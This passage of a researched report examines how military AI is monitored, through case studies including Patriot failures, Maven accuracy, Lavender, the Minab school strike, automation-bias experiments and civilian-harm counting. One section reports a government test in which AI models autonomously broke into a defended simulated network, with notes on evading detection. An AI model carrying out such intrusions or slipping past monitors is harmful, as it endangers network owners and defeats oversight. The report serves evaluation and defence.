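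MITRE ATLAS, run by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI, with case studies. A tester can use it as a checklist, but it mainly describes techniques, so a squadron could not look up whether its own version of a system is vulnerable. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, works with industry and allied agencies and issues advice on secure deployment. Its 2024 guidance recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs and setting alerts for suspicious behaviour.

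Many practitioners still don't know where to report problems with AI models. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked where to report model behaviour, as opposed to traditional security flaws, and found the answer "unclear still". The study also cites research finding that no central body exists for reporting AI flaws, that incident databases use different criteria, and that some organisations lack the expertise to recognise an attack on their AI. Companies have little incentive to report incidents that might embarrass them.

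The need for secrecy makes disclosing a vulnerability harder for an army. If the programme office publishes the tape weakness in June, opponents can exploit it until August. If it tells nobody, the ally goes on flying a detector that misses taped trucks. The army may also want to keep the flaw secret for offensive use, because an opponent's detector derived from the same public model may have the same blind spot. The US government has a formal procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials weigh the intelligence value of a flaw against the risk to everyone who uses the software.

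The case for keeping a flaw secret during repair depends on how likely others are to find it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 software flaws that were unknown to the suppliers. They estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7 per cent of such a collection within a year. At that rate, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw during a nine-week repair is about 1 per cent, so a short period of secrecy carries little risk. If AI raised the yearly figure to 50 per cent, the chance would be about 11 per cent. No one has measured the equivalent rate for tape on vehicles.

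A reasonable compromise is to immediately tell every unit, ally and supplier that has an affected version, over protected channels, and to publish a general description after the repair. But each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak.

### How much time defenders have

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberate way in. It then asked OpenAI's models to break in without human help. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

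| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. All twelve attempts succeeded, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate on this network under these conditions is at least 78 per cent.

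The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show how the public versions would perform. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

An earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was less alarming. The model completed every task in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Different targets or AISI's setup error may explain the contrast. GPT-6 Astra also scored only 52 per cent on evading detection, compared with 51 for its predecessor. A team reading a network's logs might therefore stop an attack that would otherwise succeed, which is a good reason to monitor the servers around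 a military model as closely as the model itself.

Safeguards on the leading commercial models protect for only a limited time. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the supplier's controls, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's internal cyber evaluations. AISI measured a smaller gap in 2026 but cautioned that this did not predict how soon open models would match the latest jumps in frontier capability.

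An example from outside the laboratory is PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Researchers found two critical flaws in it with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and its developers released emergency repairs on 21 October 2026, The Next Web reported that month. Word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's December account. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. Defenders had days to respond, and some, like the commander with the tape, restricted their systems before they could repair them.

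The wider evidence of attacks is mixed. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that developers had repaired over a thousand flaws in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both could be true if attackers were using AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved was new, so promptly installing existing repairs would have stopped many of the attacks.

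Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems for flaws. At the median cost in AISI's test, twelve attacks on a copy of a military network would cost about $2,000, which is cheap enough to repeat before every release. Repair is likely to be the bottleneck. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can try a hundred methods and ignore the 99 that fail, but a programme office that installs a hundred automatic repairs must be sure that none disables the detector. An army can shorten the nine weeks by preparing its test sets, list of versions and emergency restrictions before anyone reports a flaw.

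## What reports and investigations from military operations show

Red teams and laboratories choose what they test and record the results. When a system fails in a war, outsiders learn why only if somebody kept records and later published them, so the quality of the evidence varies a lot. Inquiries provide the strongest evidence because their investigators read the records and explain their reasoning. Official claims come from people who know the system but usually want it to look successful. Anonymous testimony can expose what officials would rather hide, but readers can't check what the speaker saw. The best inquiry into a failure after fielding examined a missile defence system that contained no AI.

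### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery defending the nearby air base never fired at it. For *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), GAO auditors interviewed the engineers, read the program code and checked the Army's explanation of the failure.

The Army had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe that flew at up to twice the speed of sound. It expected each battery to move often and run for only a few hours at one site. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place for days, ran longer than planned, and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound.

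When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and looks only there, in an area called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 bits. Each tenth of a second therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After *h* hours, the error was

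error ≈ *h* × 36,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.0034 × *h* seconds

| Hours without a restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, a Patriot system could not track a Scud because the missile was outside its range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

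Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* reports that an earlier software update had contributed to the problem. Patriot needs only the interval between two times, so equal errors in both would have cancelled out. But the update had put a more accurate time conversion into only some parts of the program, so the computer subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

Recording where each Scud appeared inside the range gate could have shown the error growing long before the first failure, whereas a count of successful tracks would have looked normal for most of the first day. Patriot had no built-in recorder. Israeli commanders had such data because they attached external recorders to their Patriots, but US commanders refused to use them for fear that they might shut the system down unexpectedly.

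| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Army's Patriot office receives Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | The office warns users about "very long run times" |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

The office took only five days to find the cause and write a repair, but its advice to users was much worse. Patriot officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50 per cent. The Israeli data showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit was 8 × 50 / 20 = 20 hours. The Army did not calculate this at the time because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to matter, so the warning on 21 February gave no limit in hours.

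Users could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. An order to restart every eight hours would have kept the range gate on target while the software was in transit. Such an order might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because Patriot could track a Scud and still fail to destroy it. The Army's project manager said that Patriot had succeeded against 70 per cent of the Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that his two main documents did not support the figure.

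### Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In another incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Defense Science Board (2005), the public summary of a classified inquiry by a panel of Pentagon advisers, covers all three incidents.

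Patriot did very well on the measure that mattered most to its mission, intercepting ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Tracking only interceptions would not have revealed a problem.

Explanations of the Tornado's loss differ in how much they blame Patriot. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report recorded that US Central Command, which ran the war, said the Patriot crew had followed procedure and blamed a fault in the aircraft's transponder, which answers radio signals to identify the aircraft as friendly. The Register (2004) reported that the British board of inquiry also found Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, too wide.

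The Defense Science Board went further than Central Command. It found that the identification system had performed very poorly in general, that Patriot batteries received little information from other air defence systems, and that crews had learned to trust largely automatic software. An army that accepted Central Command's explanation might repair some transponders without fixing these other problems. But the board also noted that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

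Patriot batteries observed friendly aircraft so often that even a very rare error was dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 for each missile Patriot engaged. The panel estimated that the roughly 60 batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If the software mistook one in a million for a missile, three million observations would produce three mistakes on average. At that rate, a test with 10,000 observations would have only a 1 per cent chance of producing a mistake.

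The identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support to fix it. It recommended safe return routes for aircraft and more operator control. Giving operators more control has a drawback, because Patriot's automatic design suits a heavy missile attack, when people may have too little time to examine each target.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

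Project Maven's vision models find objects in satellite images, video and radar, and feed their results into Palantir's Maven Smart System. The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts; in bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists snow, dense foliage, decoys and changeable desert terrain among the things that cause Maven problems.

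Journalists reported these official figures without explaining how the Pentagon chose the images. The average also depends on how many images were taken in bad weather. Suppose a fifth of them were, and Maven was right 30 per cent of the time on those. To average 60 per cent overall, it must have been right 67.5 per cent of the time in good weather. If bad weather then affected half the images, the average would fall to about 49 per cent even though the model had not changed. A unit would do better to track accuracy separately for each condition.

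A less accurate model can still be worth using if it searches far more ground. If analysts have time to search images containing 100 vehicles, they identify 84, while a model that searches ten times as many images identifies 600 of 1,000. But these accuracy figures do not distinguish between missing a tank and mistaking a tractor for one, and the second error could put a farmer on a target list.

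No accuracy figures for Maven newer than the 2024 percentages appear to be public, and those percentages cannot be assumed to hold for today's models. More recent figures measure the volume of targets, not how many were right. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson puts the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it gained language models and 5,000 afterwards.

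The US military may also be unable to tell which strikes involved AI. In February 2024, it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said machine learning had helped to identify targets. The military later acknowledged that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

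Airwars, an independent group, has no access to the military's records, so it cannot establish whether AI contributed to al-Rawi's death. The spokesperson's second answer is still useful evidence about monitoring, because officials have little reason to invent such an embarrassing gap. Nobody can calculate how often AI-supported strikes go wrong unless strikes can be linked to the software's output. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, now puts a standard label on intelligence products made with AI. This would help if the label were carried through to the record of the strike.

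### How fast armed forces update their models

Project AMMO, which the US Navy ran with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, aims to speed up updates to the software that recognises mines and other objects in sonar data from underwater drones. Its official backers say an update that used to take about six months now takes days. This claim does not cover the accuracy of the updated models, and it is unclear whether the shorter time includes collecting and labelling new sonar recordings.

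If the claim is right, slow retraining is no longer the main delay. Suppose a crew needs 60 days in new waters to notice that its detector has become worse. With a six-month update, the detector performs badly for about 240 days. With a five-day update, it performs badly for 65 days, 60 of them before the crew notices. The Navy can check its detector more easily than an army searching for trucks can, because it can send a diver or another drone to inspect a suspicious object on the seabed, and it can lay dummy mines.

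Ukraine has more combat footage than any navy has sonar recordings of mines. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022, which developers could use to train AI. Footage only makes retraining possible, however, and there do not appear to be any public comparisons of the same drone's hit rate before and after an update.

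The available testimony is less favorable than the promotional figures. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His estimate comes from experience, not measurement, but it is more believable than a manufacturer's boast because he is admitting a weakness in his own industry's technology.

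Ukraine flies enough drones to measure properly whether new targeting software works better than the old. A unit could assign the two versions to flights at random and record how often each locks on to the right target. The unit would need about 390 flights with each version to detect a rise in correct lock-ons from 45 to 55 per cent, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power. It would have to repeat the comparison when the Russians changed their camouflage.

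### The reported check of Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published anonymous intelligence officers' accounts of an Israeli system called Lavender. The officers said Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups, and that its list contained 37,000 people at one stage.

According to the same accounts, early in the war intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved the list for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the main check was whether the target was a man.

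If the check covered 300 people and was right about 270 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy would be roughly 86 to 93 per cent. That sample would be large enough to give a fair estimate at the time, provided that staff chose people at random and could establish who belonged to an armed group. But a precise estimate does not show that 90 per cent accuracy is acceptable. A 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked.

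A single check is also little guide to the system's accuracy in later months. The officers said the army changed the score needed to get onto the list, and a lower threshold would normally admit more people on weaker evidence. Phones also changed hands. If a fighter gives his phone to a cousin, the correct label for that phone changes while its record may look the same, much as happened with the farm trucks. The army would have needed to check new samples after each threshold change and at regular intervals in between.

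The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The six officers gave detailed testimony, but the public cannot check it. The army provided no data on errors with its denial. Records of what analysts did with each name would settle much of the disagreement.

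### AI-supported targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command, who called this nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) adds that the command acknowledged using a range of AI tools to manage data. The number of targets hit reached 5,500 by 11 March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and 13,000 over 38 days. The Pentagon's AI chief later credited Maven with helping to strike those 13,000 targets.

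Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. Citing press reports, Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The two figures of 1,000 are easy to confuse. One counts targets that US forces hit, and the other counts targets that software reportedly helped to generate or rank. There is no public figure for how many targets are in both groups, and it is not known how many of the 13,000 targets would have been on the list without AI.

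### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing at least 157 people, including 123 children (Airwars, 2026). The Pentagon opened an inquiry, and investigators submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress cited in a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent. Central Command then kept the report. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September, journalists were still describing the review as unreleased.

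No published official inquiry establishes what went wrong. The account below comes mostly from anonymous people who had seen or heard about the investigation, often as relayed by a second news outlet.

The accounts agree most closely about the data. The school was once in the same compound as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, but satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that officers had created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency that did not reflect this change.

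According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, at least one analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a software tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. These are failures of ordinary database software rather than of AI.

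Senior officials may also have bypassed repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials did this for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. If this is right, better drift detection would not have been enough, because the warnings did not stop anyone from using the record.

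Accounts differ on whether AI was to blame for the school strike in Iran. In March, investigators were still asking whether AI models or other data tools were at fault, according to a New York Times report quoted by Futurism. A week later, former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the base would have been on a list compiled over many years, while AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

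In September, officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. A newsletter summarised this under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline greatly overstates the officials' account, in which AI was one of several factors, and the review itself is unpublished. It remains unknown whether Maven or Claude suggested the school as a target, ranked it or had any effect on the decision. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), a legal scholar places responsibility with the Pentagon. That position does not depend on what the software did, because commanders decide what to strike and how carefully to check it.

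A simple safeguard would be to block strikes on any fixed target whose record nobody has recently confirmed. If a check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, which 63 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. All 13,000 would need 6,500 hours. That is a lot of work but not impossible, especially as planners can check many fixed targets before a war starts. Some targeting experts also suggest automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any mismatch. Such a comparison might have flagged the school, which had a public online presence for years.

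### Who can observe and change a commercial model

The military used Claude in the Iran campaign through Palantir's platform, so several organisations each controlled part of the system. The table shows a typical arrangement for a commercial model on a classified network, though the details can vary by contract.

| Party | What it can normally observe | What it can normally change |
|---|---|---|
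| Model supplier, such as Anthropic | Tests on its own copy, but little of the classified use | The next version, which the customer must accept |
| Platform company, such as Palantir | How documents and instructions reach the model, if its staff have access | Data feeds, instructions and which model the platform calls |
| Cloud company that hosts the model | Computing load and outages | Availability |
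| The Pentagon | Inputs, outputs and what happened afterwards, if it records them | Permissions, version and whether to use the model at all |
| Operator | The answers on one screen | Whether to accept each answer |

No party has everything it needs to investigate a failure. Suppose the model began to leave schools out of its summaries of target files. An operator might notice one omission. The Pentagon could find a pattern if it had saved the summaries and the original files. Anthropic would know most about how the model was trained, but it might not be allowed to see the files. Palantir might discover that the model was working normally and that its own software had stopped sending the model the relevant pages.

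In an ordinary commercial service, by contrast, the supplier runs the model itself. The supplier can often observe use and replace the model without the customer doing anything, so a baseline can become outdated overnight.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed control over fielded models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, which barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, though Airwars cites reports that US forces kept using Claude widely in Iran.

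Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from data the government may lawfully buy. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent this kind of surveillance.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. It objected that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It also feared that a supplier could switch off or alter a model that soldiers were relying on in battle. Anthropic told a federal court that it could not do either once Claude was running on the military's classified systems.

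These statements come from the two parties to a dispute and are not independent findings. Monitoring could supply facts that both cases depend on. If Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, it has to rely on the Pentagon's records to tell whether the military respects Anthropic's limits. An independent engineer could test the Pentagon's fear by checking who has access to the model and how updates reach it.

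President Trump's June 2026 memorandum bars companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

The clause would protect baselines from secret changes, but it could delay urgent repairs. A fix to a military assistant like the one Microsoft made to Copilot might count as a material modification and have to wait for approval. The government could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on an emergency procedure that includes a test the repaired model must pass.

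Officials with approval rights would also have to run their own comparisons to judge a change, because a supplier's average score can hide tasks that the new version does worse.

The government's other protection is to use several suppliers, so that a refusal by one company doesn't leave it without a model. The Pentagon has moved from one supplier to eight on its most highly classified networks, but this multiplies the testing. If the planning headquarters described earlier gave each supplier's model the same 1,000 test runs, it would have 8,000 plans to assess. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,000 hours of reading, or about a year's work for one planner, every time all eight suppliers release a new model.

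Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing access to the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Nguyen argues that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open whether the supplier, the president, the courts or Congress decides what it may lawfully do. He wants Congress to write the limits on surveillance into law and to fund independent evaluation. A statute would apply equally to all eight suppliers, whatever terms each had negotiated.

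## How effects on operators, civilians and rights can be measured

A legal limit on military AI protects people only if someone can tell when a user crosses it. Broader aims, such as keeping human judgment in targeting, also need a way to tell whether they are being met. To monitor an ethical effect, an army has to choose a measure of it that people can count or time, and then work out how that measure could be misleading.

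### Six things to record

| Measure | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that operators reject, and why | The unit and the platform company | A careful analyst and a careless one can have the same rate |
| Seconds per decision | The platform's logs | The clock misses checks outside the software |
| Error rates by place and group | The unit, if it confirms answers | Equal error rates can hide unequal harm |
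| Civilian harm per operation | The command, hospitals, residents, outside investigators | An army that does not look will find little |
| Use outside the approved purpose | The platform's logs and the approving authority | A very broad purpose produces no breaches |
| Complaints answered | Legal and claims offices | People who fear the army may not complain |

In its second September, the imaginary aerial detector produced 1,000 "military" boxes a week, of which 50 were wrong. An analyst who rejects exactly those 50 and one who rejects 50 at random both have a rejection rate of 5 per cent, but the second lets through all but two or three of the errors. The unit can distinguish between them by adding old boxes with known answers, on a copy of the system that has no connection to anyone who orders strikes. It should also record why analysts reject boxes, because "wrong object" indicates an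 error by the detector, while "civilians nearby" is a judgment the detector was never supposed to make.

Operators also cannot reject what the software never shows them. In classic automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives the machine's choice too much weight. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow the options long before a commander knows they have made a choice. To measure this, staff could search the raw material behind a random sample of recommendations and list what the system left out.

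Decision times also need careful interpretation. A log might show 20 seconds for a target that an analyst had already studied for an hour on another screen, or ten minutes for one left open while he was at lunch. Times on the planted errors are more informative, because someone who is really checking will usually take longer over them.

Software can have equal error rates across groups and still produce unfair results. Suppose it marks people as suspected fighters in two districts, each with 10,000 civilians. In both, it marks 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. The first district has 1,000 fighters, so its list contains 900 fighters and 100 civilians. The second has only 100 fighters, so its list contains 90 fighters and 100 civilians. The error rates are the same, but civilians make up 10 per cent of the first list and more than half of the second. Comparing error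 rates by religion or ethnicity raises another problem, because the army would first have to collect that information.

Uses outside a system's approved purpose are easy to count if that purpose is narrow. If an office approved an assistant for summarising reports, a request to rank named people is a breach. If the approved purpose were as wide as "any lawful use", the same request might not be one.

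Two useful measures for complaints are the share that receive a reasoned reply by a deadline and the number that lead to a correction or payment. But people wrongly placed on a secret list seldom find out, and so seldom complain, so an official outside the unit would also need to check a random sample of the list.

Civilian practice offers few measures to copy. Rao and colleagues write that the unsolved difficulties of monitoring include capturing feedback between people and AI and defining measures of benefit to people.

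### Whether people defer to AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* puts it first among the dangers of human–machine teams. Experiments have found both automation bias and the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good.

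Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants saw each partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. Most then received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after receiving its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures measure how willing people were to defer to the AI, not how often they made mistakes, since the advice was often right. A short introductory course might therefore make some users more deferential, which is a reason to test them afterwards.

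*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

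The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of trials for cadets and 45 per cent for the public. These figures are probably far too high, because the coding appears to count people as averse when they started with the right answer and kept it, even though they rejected nothing. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A unit would make the same mistake if it counted every unchanged answer as a rejection.

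Cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent of the time when told it was still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. If officers respond to test status, they need to know when a test is out of date. A system labelled "extensively tested" in September may not have been tested in snow, and the label could lead officers to trust it too much in December.

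The difference between cadets and the public may not come from training, since the cadets volunteered and the public had answered three years earlier, in 2022. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to look for a tank because the detector did not mark one.

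A much larger trial, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reached a different conclusion. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no automation bias.

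That finding concerns how people treat software compared with human officers. Someone can trust officers more and still approve too many of the software's bad recommendations. Closing that gap in trust is an improvement only if the extra recommendations people approve are good ones. People may also be more careful in a study than on their hundredth target of a shift, which could partly explain why the finding differs from the anonymous accounts of 20-second checks in Gaza.

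A third possibility is that AI advice makes little difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a person approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those of an object detector, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, although 81 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In one series, cadets made many more wrong decisions when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not noticeably help. The team had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels.

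These percentages should not be applied to a working headquarters, where the tasks, stakes and users differ, but the same method can be used there. A unit can give its own analysts a mixture of right and wrong advice from its own software and count how often they follow each. It should repeat the test when the software improves, since a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems. It should also count how often analysts reject good advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

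### Whether people lose skills

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI after they had begun using AI that marks suspicious areas.

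*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4 per cent) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other recorded factors.

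The AI was not assigned at random, so the season or the mix of patients could also have changed. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian follow-up trial, also describes the evidence as scarce.

The task resembles an analyst's search for vehicles in aerial photographs, and an army may need its analysts' unaided skill if jamming cuts off the detection software. The army can also measure skill loss better than the hospitals could, because it can use test images with known answers. To detect a fall of the same size, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power, it would need about 820 answers before the software arrives and 820 some months later. Ten analysts could each search 82 images in each round, though the army would need somewhat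 more answers because those from the same analyst tend to be similar. Some analysts should continue without the software for comparison, and the army will have no baseline if it waits to start testing until everyone uses it.

Dobos and colleagues discuss a related worry called moral deskilling, in which people who hand over hard ethical decisions become worse at making them. Their experiment did not test for this. An army could try to do so by having officers decide difficult cases without software every year and having experienced lawyers mark both their decisions and their reasons.

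### Counting civilian harm

A military inquiry usually starts with the military's own strike logs, aircraft video and intelligence. In US practice, investigators accept a report of harm if they judge it more likely than not to be true. They know where their own bombs fell, but aerial video does not show who was inside a building. They may also dismiss a report that they cannot match to a strike.

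Airwars researchers collect local news, social media posts, photographs and victims' names, often in the local language. They grade the evidence for each incident and give a minimum and maximum number of deaths. This method can reveal deaths that no pilot saw. It is less reliable where people have no internet connection, several air forces are bombing the same town, or it is unclear whether a dead man was a fighter.

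The two methods can produce very different totals. In 2019 Airwars and Amnesty International estimated that the US-led coalition's 2017 campaign in Raqqa, Syria, had killed more than 1,600 civilians, while the coalition had admitted 159 deaths. Visits to strike sites can help settle such disputes. In a 2017 article in The New York Times Magazine, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported that one in five of the coalition strikes they investigated in northern Iraq had killed civilians, about 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged.

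Two incomplete lists can also give an idea of what both missed. Suppose the military lists 150 harmful incidents, an outside group lists 400, and 100 appear on both. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is

150 × 400 / 100 = 600

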